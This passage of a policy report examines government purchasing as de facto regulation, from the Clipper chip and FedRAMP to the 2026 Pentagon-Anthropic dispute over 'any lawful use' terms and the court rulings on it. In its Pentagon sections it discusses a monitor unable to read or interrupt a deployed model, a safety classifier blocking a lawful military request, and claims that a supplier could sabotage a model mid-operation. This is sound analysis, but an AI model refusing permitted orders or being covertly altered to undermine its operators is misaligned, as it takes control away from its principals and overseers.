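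Blaze found the best-known flaw, which he published in 1994. The packet containing the locked session key ended with a checksum, a short number the receiving chip used to confirm that the packet was genuine. The chip would not unscramble a call if the number was wrong. But the checksum was only 16 bits long, so it had 65,536 possible values. A user could try random packets until one passed, which took less than an hour on average with the equipment Blaze tested. The receiving chip would then work normally and the call would keep its strong encryption, but police would find only meaningless data where the session key should have been.

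The method was too slow for most phone calls but practical for stored messages or email. The flaw was more an embarrassment than a setback for the program, since hardly anyone outside government was buying the device. It is therefore probably not the main reason Clipper failed.

Congress held hearings on May 3, 1994, on both Clipper and a separate FBI proposal about wiretapping digital phone networks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has the hearing documents in its archive. The FBI asked for a mandate for the phone networks, and in October Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which requires carriers to build systems that police can tap. Congress did not regulate private encryption, and the act requires a carrier to decrypt a customer's messages only if the carrier supplied the encryption and holds the key.

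The administration began to retreat that summer. Representative Maria Cantwell, whose district near Seattle included many software companies, was pushing for an amendment to loosen the export controls on encryption. In July Vice President Al Gore wrote to her that the government would consider alternatives to Clipper for computer networks, and she stopped pushing for the amendment. This resembles the bargain in the economists' models, in which a concession persuades a campaigner to stop seeking a law. The controls lasted for several more years.

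The Clipper chip was defunct by 1996. AT&T's phone device was the only product that ever used it. The government was the device's only major customer, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years, according to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*. Later in the decade, members of Congress introduced bills to forbid mandatory key escrow, but none became law. The dispute resembled a backlash, but it does not count as one in this report because it produced no statute.

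### Why buying power failed

The government could dominate sales of AT&T's device without having much influence on encryption in general. Nine thousand phones were a large order for one product but a tiny share of the country's telephones. An encrypted phone is also useful only if the person at the other end has a compatible one, and most people who wanted private calls did not need to call the FBI offices that had them.

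The feature the government was paying for made the product worse for everyone else. Private developers who followed California's green-building standard could hope for higher rents, but private buyers of a Clipper phone paid more and accepted a risk that others could listen. Lower prices might have helped a little, but encryption software would still have been cheaper and would have let buyers control the key.

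The same reasoning applies to some AI contract terms. A bank gains nothing from an "any lawful use" clause, so suppliers have little reason to offer it outside government. The Pentagon may get the terms it wants for its own use without changing commercial contracts.

### Agreements with foreign-owned carriers

The US government regulated one part of the telecom industry through private deals for more than twenty years. A company needs a license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to carry calls and data between the United States and other countries. From the late 1990s, an informal group of security and law enforcement officials, later known as Team Telecom, reviewed applications from companies with foreign owners and often asked them to sign a security agreement. The FCC usually waited for the group's answer and then made compliance with the agreement a condition of the license.

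Global Crossing, which owned a worldwide network of undersea cables, signed an agreement with the US government in 2003, when a Singaporean company was buying control of it. It promised to keep a network center in the United States that officials could visit at short notice, and to have screened American citizens handle surveillance requests. The government bought nothing through such agreements, but they set rules of conduct for one company at a time, much as a contract does.

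No statute fixed the group's membership or deadlines, and some reviews took years. In April 2020 President Trump signed Executive Order 13913, which turned the group into a formal committee and gave it 120 days for a first review and 90 more for difficult cases. The agreements continued under the new committee. Because the change came from the president, not Congress, it is not codification in the sense used here, but the private arrangement clearly became the model for the official one.

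### What separates the cases

| | BT and Huawei | Clipper chip | Carrier agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market share | 35 percent of 4G radio equipment, 45 percent of full-fiber access | Almost no sales outside government | Foreign-owned carriers seeking a license |
| Installed base | Equipment across the national network | Several thousand phones planned, most of those bought never used | Networks already in service or about to open |
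| Alternatives for buyers | Mainly two other large suppliers, Ericsson and Nokia | Cheap software, or no encryption | None for a carrier that needed the license |
| Result | Statute after almost 16 years, removal after 22 | Abandoned after about 3 years | Executive order after more than 20 years |

The availability of alternatives seems to matter more than how much the government spends. The US government spent at most about $9 million on the first Clipper phones, but a much larger order would still have left private buyers free to use encryption software. It spent nothing on the carrier agreements, which lasted because a carrier could not do business without the FCC's approval. In Britain, the operators had few alternatives, which is why the law had to wait for them.

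An installed base can also develop without anyone deciding to create one. 5G did not exist in 2005, so no British official could have chosen Huawei for it then. The later choice of Huawei for 5G followed from a series of purchases that each made sense to the company buying, and from a technical link between successive generations of equipment.

AI models lack some of these features. An agency that reaches a model over the internet has no masts to dismantle, and several developers sell comparable products. A model inside a classified system is harder to replace, because officials have to test its successor and rebuild the software around it. An agency that wanted to avoid Britain's position could require, before it signs, that a competitor's model can run in the same system. A buyer of AI can test this in advance, whereas BT's contract could not have guaranteed it for 5G.

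## Cloud cases: security approval, free upgrades and renegotiated terms

Cloud services resemble AI models more closely than phone masts do. An agency rents cloud services over the internet, the supplier updates them when it likes, and most customers use the same product on the same standard terms. Governments have bought them in quantity for about fifteen years, so we can see what happened to the rules they set as customers. Congress wrote one purchasing program into law, and one government's contract changed the terms that a supplier offered to businesses around the world.

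### FedRAMP, from memo to statute

Before 2011 each US agency checked the security of a cloud service for itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) let them share the work. It began with a memo to the agencies' technology chiefs from the federal chief information officer, Steven VanRoekel (2011), in *Security Authorization of Information Systems in Cloud Computing Environments*. An approval normally went through four steps:

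1. The cloud company had an accredited outside firm test its service against a common list of security controls.
2. A joint board reviewed the results. Its members were the chief information officers of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA, the central purchasing agency.
3. If the board was satisfied, it issued a provisional approval. An agency could also do its own review using the same standards.
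4. Other agencies could reuse the file when they decided whether to allow the service on their own systems.

Under the memo, agencies had to ensure that their contracts required cloud providers to meet FedRAMP's standards, and the program office at GSA wrote model clauses. Services that agencies were already using or buying had two years to comply.

FedRAMP approved 20 services in its first four years and had approved 240 by 2021, according to the Congressional Record (2022). GSA estimated that reusing approvals had saved agencies $716 million in the program's first decade. Representative Gerry Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, still wanted a statute, because the program existed "as an orphan only by an executive action". He had worked on the bill for more than five years. When the House debated it in September 2022, he said the House would be passing a version for the sixth time and that the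 Senate had never considered one on the floor. Congress included the bill in the annual defense act, which President Biden signed on December 23, 2022 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Codified*, 2023).

The House debate does not support the idea that the memo displaced legislation during the eleven years before the statute. No speaker argued that the memo made a law unnecessary, and supporters from both parties cited the program's success as a reason to pass one. The memo may have made the bill less urgent, since agencies could keep using FedRAMP whether or not the Senate acted.

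The table compares the original program with the one that the act and a 2024 White House memo created.

| | Under the 2011 memo | Under the 2022 act and the 2024 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A memo that the White House could cancel | A statute that expires five years after enactment, in December 2027 |
| Management | An office at GSA | The same |
| Governing board | Three chief information officers, who also approved individual services | Up to seven officials, who set requirements but do not approve individual services |
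| Reuse of approvals | Agencies could start from an existing approval | Agencies must presume that an approved service's security assessment is adequate |
| Outside testing firms | Accredited firms test the services | The same, but the firms must disclose foreign interests |
| Contracts | Agencies must include FedRAMP's requirements | The same |

The presumption of adequacy was the most important change. White House budget director Shalanda Young (2024) explained to agencies in *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* that they can depart from it only if they have a "demonstrable need" for more security or find the existing file seriously deficient. Congress left the security controls to officials, as it had with the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules.

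Young's memo canceled VanRoekel's. FedRAMP now describes the result as effectively a new program with the same name, although it said in its announcement of the act (FedRAMP 2023) that Congress had codified the existing one. The legal authority was new, but this is the clearest codification among the historical cases, because the program's name, home agency and method all came from VanRoekel's memo and the sponsors said they were codifying it.

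Companies that already had approvals gained the most. Young's memo provided for the old board's provisional approvals to be redesignated, so their holders kept their place. The presumption also made each approval more valuable, because every other agency now had to start by accepting it. Connolly counted more than 280 participating providers, about 30 percent of them small businesses, so the benefit did not go only to the largest companies. Newcomers still had to complete the whole review. Young limited this advantage by letting agencies require FedRAMP approval for a contract award only if enough vendors could compete or an exception to the competition rules applied.

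### Approval for a product already in use

Agencies could use a service while FedRAMP was still reviewing it. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, reported on one such case, GCC High, a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. The Justice Department approved it in early 2020 after its own review and soon deployed it. FedRAMP's reviewers received the file that April and asked for diagrams showing where the system encrypted data moving between servers, but Microsoft never supplied any they considered adequate. In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the process and told Microsoft it would have to start again.

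Meanwhile, GCC High was spreading to other agencies and to defense contractors. The Justice Department could not easily give it up, and in December 2023 its chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, took Microsoft's side in a meeting with FedRAMP. A new FedRAMP director reopened the review in 2024. His team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture", but FedRAMP approved the product on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks. According to an internal summary, a refusal would affect agencies already using it.

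Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided comprehensive documentation, fixed problems where possible and met the conditions of its approval. John Bergin, who represented Microsoft in the talks, said FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams it wanted. Rogers joined Microsoft in 2025, and the company denied that the hiring was connected to the approval.

FedRAMP officials relaxed their standards for a product that was already installed, much as Britain relaxed its timetable for removing Huawei. The standards had a statutory basis by then, but Congress had not changed the statute to suit Microsoft. Officials accommodated the company when they applied the law, so this is entrenchment only in a loose sense. The presumption of adequacy makes the decision more serious, because other agencies must now start by presuming that a file is adequate even though the government's own reviewers doubted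 it.

The statute has protected FedRAMP from cancellation by memo but not from budget cuts. The Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency cut FedRAMP's staff to about two dozen, and the program's $10 million budget is its lowest in a decade. Former employees told ProPublica that the program has become little more than a rubber stamp, while GSA says oversight is now stronger. The act will also lapse unless Congress renews it before the end of 2027. Representative James Walkinshaw of Virginia has argued for renewal, according to Fed Gov Today's *FedRAMP Reauthorization Can Turn Recent Progress Into Lasting Reform*.

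### Microsoft's free upgrades

Microsoft also strengthened its position in the US government while FedRAMP was reviewing GCC High. In late 2020 the government discovered that Russian hackers had broken into several agencies, partly by exploiting a flaw in a Microsoft product. Many federal employees had a Microsoft license called G3, which lacked security features that might have alerted their agencies. Those features came with the G5 license, whose retail price was nearly 60 percent higher. At a hearing in February 2021, Representative Jim Langevin asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whether the company was treating basic security as a source of profit.

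In a 2024 investigation, ProPublica reported that the White House wanted Microsoft to include its advanced security tools in the licenses agencies already had. A Microsoft executive said that giving them away permanently was out of the question, so the company proposed giving agencies the G5 security features free for up to a year and sending consultants to install them and train staff. At a White House cybersecurity summit in August 2021, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services.

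The consultants mattered because an earlier free trial of one security tool had attracted fewer agencies than Microsoft hoped. Once the consultants had installed the new features and staff had learned to use them, an agency would have had to repeat that work to switch to a competitor. Former salespeople told ProPublica that every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military services, began paying for G5 at renewal in 2022 and 2023. Many civilian agencies did the same, according to Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesperson who now works for the rival security company Trellix.

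Microsoft's sales staff also advised agencies to save money by dropping competitors' security products, since G5 did the same work. Trellix and another security company, Proofpoint, said they lost federal business. Much of this account comes from competitors and former employees, most of them anonymous. The Defense Department confirmed that it had upgraded, but said it had tested several vendors' products and followed purchasing law.

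Federal agencies may accept free services if the provider agrees in writing that it will not be paid. Microsoft said it had such agreements for the consultants, but it treated the G5 features as a 100 percent discount on existing contracts. James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, argued that the offer might violate the federal rule against accepting gratuities from companies that seek government business. This reading stretches the rule, which normally concerns personal benefits such as meals and sports tickets, and Nagle knew of no case that had applied it to an offer like Microsoft's.

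The objection about competition is stronger. Agencies generally have to compare bids before they buy, but by the time these agencies had to pay, one bidder's product was already running on their computers. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar, said the free services let the government bypass competition and locked it in for later purchases. Christopher Sagers, an antitrust professor at Cleveland State University, thought Microsoft might have illegally used its already dominant position to exclude competitors.

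Microsoft replied that its only goal was to meet an urgent government request. It said that agencies were free to use other vendors and had never promised to buy the licenses. It also said at first that the White House had reviewed the deal for antitrust concerns. Tim Wu, the presidential adviser involved, said he had only had a short phone call with Smith and had approved nothing. Microsoft then corrected its statement and called the conversation informal.

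The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft in November 2024, covering its cloud, licensing, cybersecurity and AI businesses, as Fortune (2024) reported. By February 2026 the FTC was asking competitors how Microsoft bundles security and AI software with Windows and Office, but it had not reached a final decision, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026).

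The free upgrades produced vendor lock-in. They do not count as entrenchment, because no law was changed to accommodate them. They somewhat resemble displacement, since officials who wanted better security in every license accepted a temporary version instead. But ProPublica's account names no legislator who dropped a bill because of the offer, and two senators, Ron Wyden and Eric Schmitt, were still criticizing the Pentagon's dependence on Microsoft in 2024. In the economists' models, a voluntary concession is a cost to the company that makes it. Microsoft gave up a year's fees and gained customers who paid more afterward, so a concession of this kind can be worth making without any threat of regulation. ProPublica notes that AI companies have since offered their own products to agencies at token prices, such as $1 for ChatGPT.

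### The Dutch government's privacy terms

The Dutch government used its position as a Microsoft customer to change the company's terms. An office in the Ministry of Justice and Security negotiates with Microsoft for about 300,000 government workstations, according to *Impact assessment shows privacy risks Microsoft Office ProPlus Enterprise* by the Dutch consultancy Privacy Company. The ministry hired the consultancy to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a risk study that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires before an organization handles personal data in a risky way, and published the results on November 7, 2018.

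The assessors found that Office was sending Microsoft diagnostic data (records of how people used the software) on a large scale without telling users. Users could not switch the collection off, and they could not see what the data contained because it was encoded (Computer Weekly's *Dutch audit finds Microsoft Office leaks confidential data*). TechRadar reported that the assessment listed eight high risks, including storing sensitive data unlawfully and keeping data for too long.

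The assessors also disagreed with Microsoft about its legal role. The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles it on a controller's instructions. Microsoft called itself a processor, but the assessors concluded that it made enough of the decisions to be a joint controller, which has heavier duties.

The government's own summary, Rijksoverheid's *Memo* (2019), concluded that Office did not meet all the GDPR's requirements. Afifi-Sabet's *Users told to ditch OneDrive and Office 365* reported that Microsoft agreed to make changes by April 2019 and that the government blocked as much of the data flow as it could in the meantime. The GDPR allowed fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

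In early May 2019 the ministry and Microsoft agreed on new terms for the whole central government. Privacy Company's *Assessment MS Office 365 Web & apps* describes the main ones:

- Microsoft would act only as a processor for all its online services.
- It could use personal data for only three defined purposes.
- It could not use the data for profiling, data analytics, market research or advertising.
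- The government could audit Microsoft's compliance.

The agreement also barred Microsoft from using diagnostic data to recommend products customers had not bought. The government promised to have an independent auditor check compliance every year and to publish a summary, according to Privacy Company's *New DPIA on Microsoft Office and Windows software*. The Pentagon's cybersecurity clause at the time had no comparable check.

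The contract worked only because the buyer kept testing the product after signing. New assessments in May and June 2019 found that Microsoft had fixed the eight risks in the desktop version of Office. It had not yet done the same for the web and mobile versions, where Privacy Company found six high risks that Microsoft promised to reduce.

Microsoft made many of the technical changes to desktop Office worldwide. In November 2019 it announced new standard terms for its business cloud customers. Microsoft's *Introducing more privacy transparency for our commercial cloud customers* (2019) attributed these terms to contract changes developed with the Dutch ministry. When Microsoft published the final text, it made the terms available to all its commercial customers, from small businesses to governments, in every country. This is the strongest known case of one buyer's contract acting as a general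 rule, and the evidence is unusually direct because Microsoft itself named the contract as the source.

The worldwide terms differed from the Dutch terms, which had made Microsoft a processor for everything. Under the worldwide terms, Microsoft was a controller when it used data for certain purposes of its own, including account management, financial reporting and fighting cyberattacks, as CIO Dive explained. Other customers therefore got more clarity, and Microsoft accepted more legal responsibility, but apparently without the same strict limit on what it could do with their data.

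Pressure came from the European Data Protection Supervisor as well as the Dutch ministry. In October 2019 the supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, expressed "serious concerns" about Microsoft's contracts with them, Tech Monitor reported. It later welcomed the new terms, according to Agence Europe.

The terms probably spread because of the GDPR rather than the size of the Dutch order, since a few hundred thousand workstations are a small part of Microsoft's business. If the Dutch government could not lawfully use Office, many other European customers had the same problem, and Microsoft could solve it for all of them at once. Other customers also had reason to want the change, whereas private buyers of a Clipper phone had no reason to want the government to hold a key.

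None of the four outcomes fits this case, because the ministry was using the contract to fill in the details of an existing statute. An American agency that wanted to limit how an AI company uses its data, or a company that wanted to limit surveillance by an agency, would have much less law to rely on. The Dutch result is therefore good evidence that a contract can extend a statute's reach, but it does little to show that a contract can replace a statute.

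### The EU's law on switching cloud providers

The Dutch government renegotiated better terms with Microsoft but remained a customer. The EU's Data Act, in force since January 11, 2024, aims to make it easier for cloud customers to leave a provider. Its switching rules have applied since September 12, 2025. Cooley's *Key takeaways for cloud, SaaS, edge and other digital service providers* (2025) explains that these rules draw on the older right of European phone users to keep their number when they change companies.

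The EU Data Act sets some of the terms of cloud contracts by law. Providers must remove undue technical, contractual and commercial obstacles to switching and include the required switching terms in their contracts, according to Mondaq. Customers must be able to move their data to another provider or to their own equipment. The rules also apply to American companies with customers in the EU. Providers may charge reduced switching fees until January 12, 2027, and none after that, according to TCI Rechtsanwälte's *EU Data Act applies*.

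Techzine (2025) reported that some large providers were already dropping their data transfer charges when the rules took effect. But the Data Act still allows fixed-term contracts and proportionate fees for early termination (RPC's *The EU Data Act is live* (2025)). The law firm Taylor Wessing doubts that many customers will want to leave mid-contract, because they may have to repay early discounts and have already spent staff time choosing and testing the service. The act would probably have been of limited help to the US agencies that took Microsoft's free upgrades, since much of their switching cost came from installing new software and retraining people.

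The EU may go further and designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses as "gatekeepers", a label for dominant digital platforms that brings additional obligations (Hale, 2026, *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*).

The Data Act is a backlash in a broad sense. Legislators acted because ordinary purchases had left buyers dependent on their suppliers, though no single contract or dispute prompted the law, and most of the customers it protects are businesses.

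Lawyers disagreed about how the act treated existing contracts. The law firm Taylor Wessing read the switching rules as covering them with no grace period, while another firm, Greenberg Traurig, thought the act left the question open. The European Commission had also missed its deadline for publishing model clauses, so companies had to revise their contracts without them.

A package of amendments to EU digital law would create two narrow exemptions from the switching rules for contracts concluded on or before September 12, 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig. One would cover standard services that the provider has largely adapted for a customer. The act already has an exception for services built entirely to order.

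If the EU adopts these exemptions, they will be a small but clear example of entrenchment, because the law will make exceptions for agreements that predate it. They would also favor suppliers of customized products, which tend to be the hardest to replace. A similar law could give a government the least protection on AI models it has paid to adapt to its own systems, even though it depends on those most.

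## The Pentagon's AI agreements and the lawsuits over them

When the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about how the military could use Claude, they fought over the wording of a contract because neither side had a statute on military AI to cite. The Dutch government, by contrast, could cite the GDPR when it asked Microsoft to change its terms. The Pentagon eventually excluded Anthropic from its systems under two laws on supply chain security. A federal court in California ruled against the government under one of those laws, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for it under the other. Outsiders can follow the negotiations in unusual detail because the government put its records on a public docket after Anthropic sued.

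### From prototype agreement to ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the relationship was good for most of that time. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In June 2025, GSA and the Pentagon approved Claude through FedRAMP for the most sensitive unclassified work. A two-year prototype agreement with a $200 million ceiling followed in July.

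Anthropic's usage policy for the military was already looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits were written into the policy but not technically enforced. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude Gov, its version for national security customers. A monitoring tool scored the risk of each prompt, but the company could not read the scores and the tool could not interrupt the model.

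The dispute began in fall 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a department platform. Officials asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and allow the department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

From December 4 to March 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Amodei defended the limit on weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task where mistakes could be so grave. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI made possible kinds of monitoring that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Better models could remove the first objection, but the second depends largely on the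 law, so it would remain until a legislature acted or Anthropic changed its mind.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the department's bargaining position a general order. In an AI strategy memo, he told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. Tillipman reports that he also told the department to use models without usage-policy constraints that might limit lawful military applications. He reasoned that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not fully follow the intentions of the people who make and use them.

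Hegseth's memo needed only his signature, whereas the Pentagon's cybersecurity clause had gone through public comment before contractors had to follow it. The memo also reduced what Michael could offer, because accepting Anthropic's two limits would now depart from the secretary's instructions.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had not raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would let the government compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since together they treat Claude as both too dangerous to use and essential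 to the government.

Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that a few uses of AI could undermine democratic values or go beyond what the technology could safely do. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

### The designation and the government-wide ban

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that depended on it, including the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this ban would have stopped a company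 that sells boots to the Army from using Claude for its payroll. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for the ban on commercial activity.

Within hours, GSA suspended access to Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, the federal personnel office blocked Claude, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with the company. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about working with it. The company estimated that it would lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the measures stayed in force.

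The department wrote its justification afterward, in a four-page memo that Michael produced on Monday, March 2. But the department's regulations assign this risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, and Michael was still negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also cited the company's insistence on terms stricter than the law and what he called its increasingly hostile conduct in the press.

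Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that he thought they were "very close". On March 5 the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal was rushed and looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The disclosed wording permitted any lawful use. On the disputed subjects, it referred to existing laws and policies, including the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, surveillance law and the limits on military involvement in policing. OpenAI did not reveal what kind of contract it had signed, so outsiders can't tell which dispute procedure applies.

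Altman published an amendment on March 2. Its main sentence begins with "Consistent with applicable laws" and cites the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. It bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

The opening phrase could mean that the ban is consistent with those laws, in which case it applies in full. It could also limit the ban to what those laws already prohibit, which would add almost nothing, because the department had to obey them anyway. For example, an intelligence analyst might lawfully buy Americans' location records from a broker and ask the model to identify everyone who attended a protest. The contract forbids that request under the first reading, but under the second the department could argue that the law allows it.

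Tillipman prefers the second reading, because the agreement as a whole sets its limits by citing authorities that the Pentagon interprets. But according to the text Axios printed, the amendment also mentions tracking people with purchased personal data. That mention would be pointless if the contract banned only what the law already bans, so OpenAI would have a reasonable argument for the first reading. It would have to make that argument to the Pentagon first, since the Pentagon decides at the moment of use.

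The word "intentionally" creates a separate problem, and the lack of a published definition of "domestic surveillance" makes it worse. An analyst might ask for a map of a foreign group's contacts and also receive profiles of 40 Americans. Whether that breaks the agreement could depend on how the analyst described the task, not on what the model produced. Tillipman suggests that a definition covering foreseeable by-products and a procedure for handling them would help.

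OpenAI also says the agreement refers to laws and policies as they exist today. This could matter most for autonomous weapons, where the main rule is a Pentagon directive that the department can revise without Congress. If a later secretary removed the requirement for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, the old version might still bind the department in its dealings with OpenAI. However, government lawyers could later adopt a more permissive reading of the same text. OpenAI would then have to dispute that reading, and the dispute might last longer than the military operation at issue.

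OpenAI's clearest limit is on who may use its services. The company says the Pentagon confirmed that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use them without a new agreement. Checking which agency has an account is easier than checking what an analyst intended, but the parties could negotiate a new agreement as quickly and privately as the first.

The two companies' positions were therefore closer on subject matter than on control.

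| | What Anthropic sought | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | An explicit ban on mass surveillance of Americans | A ban on intentional surveillance, tied to existing law |
| Autonomous weapons | An explicit ban on fully autonomous use | Reference to existing Pentagon policy |
| Exceptions | Anthropic's approval, by Michael's account | A new agreement before intelligence agencies can use the service |
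| Power to interpret the limits | Anthropic would keep the power to enforce them | Mainly the department |
| Technical control in use | None over Claude Gov once deployed | A cloud service with safety systems that OpenAI runs |

Amodei told his staff in a leaked internal memo that the safety layer in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". He was describing a competitor on the day his own company lost its government business, which is a reason to discount his judgment somewhat. But the deal's wording does leave the department most of the power to decide what the limits mean.

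OpenAI was the first of several suppliers to accept the department's approach. Google was among the eight companies in the classified-network agreements of May 1, but the Pentagon's brief description of the permitted use does not show whether Google obtained a surveillance clause like OpenAI's, a stricter one or none. By then GSA had proposed a similar lawful-use requirement for civilian agencies.

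### When a safeguard blocks a lawful request

OpenAI defends its agreement mainly by pointing to the safety system it runs in its own cloud. But the agreement may be contradictory, because it permits any lawful use and also lets OpenAI operate a system that refuses some requests.

Suppose a commander asks the model to select targets without a person approving each one, and Pentagon lawyers conclude that the weapons directive permits it, but OpenAI's classifier blocks the request. The department could argue that it bought every lawful use, including this one, while OpenAI could argue that the department also agreed to the safety system. The published excerpts contain no rule for resolving this conflict. A contract could settle it in advance, for example by letting the department override a refusal in writing, or by keeping the block in place until a joint panel has reviewed it.

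Hegseth's January memo suggests how the department would want to settle the conflict. Tillipman reads the memo's preference for models without usage-policy constraints as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. On that reading, a model that refuses a lawful order is a defective product. Altman did not claim a firm right to keep the safeguards. He told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", and he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted.

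If Altman is right, the safeguards will last only while OpenAI has a clear lead over competitors that have fewer safeguards. The economists' models point to the same weakness in voluntary limits among competing companies.

OpenAI's arrangement is also hard to reconcile with the government's stated reasons for excluding Anthropic. Michael warned that Anthropic could shut Claude down during an operation, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company could not. A deployed Claude model stays the same until the department replaces it, and Anthropic cannot access it or read the prompts. To change its behavior, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the department and outside cloud providers would test before use. OpenAI can update its classifiers while the military is using the service, so it appears to have more power to interrupt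 an operation than Anthropic did.

### Two statutes and two lawsuits

Hegseth's determination relied on two laws, and a supplier has to challenge them in different courts. Anthropic therefore sued twice on March 9.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The defense authorization act for fiscal 2011 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
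| Conduct it covers | Sabotage, malicious functions or other acts by an adversary that "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Court | Federal district court in California | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: designation unlawful | September 25, 2026: designation lawful, 2 to 1 |

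Congress wrote the older law, Section 3252, because it feared that the global technology industry would expose military systems to counterfeit parts and malicious code. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems without the usual procedures for banning a contractor. But the secretary must determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and tell congressional committees which ones the department considered. The law does not let the secretary exclude a company from other agencies' contracts or forbid contractors to deal with that company on unrelated work.

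### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures with a preliminary injunction on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in August. She read Section 3252 as covering covert acts such as hacking, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. A company that states its limits and offers to leave if the customer dislikes them is not sabotaging that customer.

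The government also changed its account of the danger during the case. Michael's first court declaration warned that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic explained that it had no access to deployed models, the government argued instead that the company might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin pointed out that other technology suppliers could do the same, and that the department decided whether to install a new version. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining objection was that it did not trust Anthropic, and Lin traced that distrust to the company's public criticism.

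Lin therefore found that the government had retaliated against protected speech in violation of the First Amendment. The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the department had worked with the two limits for years without recording a concern and first threatened the designation after the dispute became public. She also cited Michael's "very close" email and the government's later talks with Anthropic about using its new model, Mythos, in sensitive work, which officials would be unlikely to pursue with a company they believed to be a saboteur.

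The years without a dispute are weak evidence about what the department would have done in 2026, because Hegseth's January memo had changed what it wanted from every supplier. The breadth of the punishment is better evidence, because a disagreement about military terms does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude or why defense contractors had to drop it from unrelated work.

Lin also found that the government should have told Anthropic its reasons and let the company respond before acting. She found that Hegseth had skipped steps the statute required. Hegseth's six letters to congressional committees were identical, and none discussed less intrusive measures. Anthropic lost on its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because it had not shown that he lacked authority to give the order.

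Her ruling did not give Anthropic the contract terms it had wanted. The department could still cancel its agreements with the company by lawful means and buy from someone else.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The appeals court deferred more to the government. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial management of how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the May 19 hearing. A month later the court combined Anthropic's second petition with its first.

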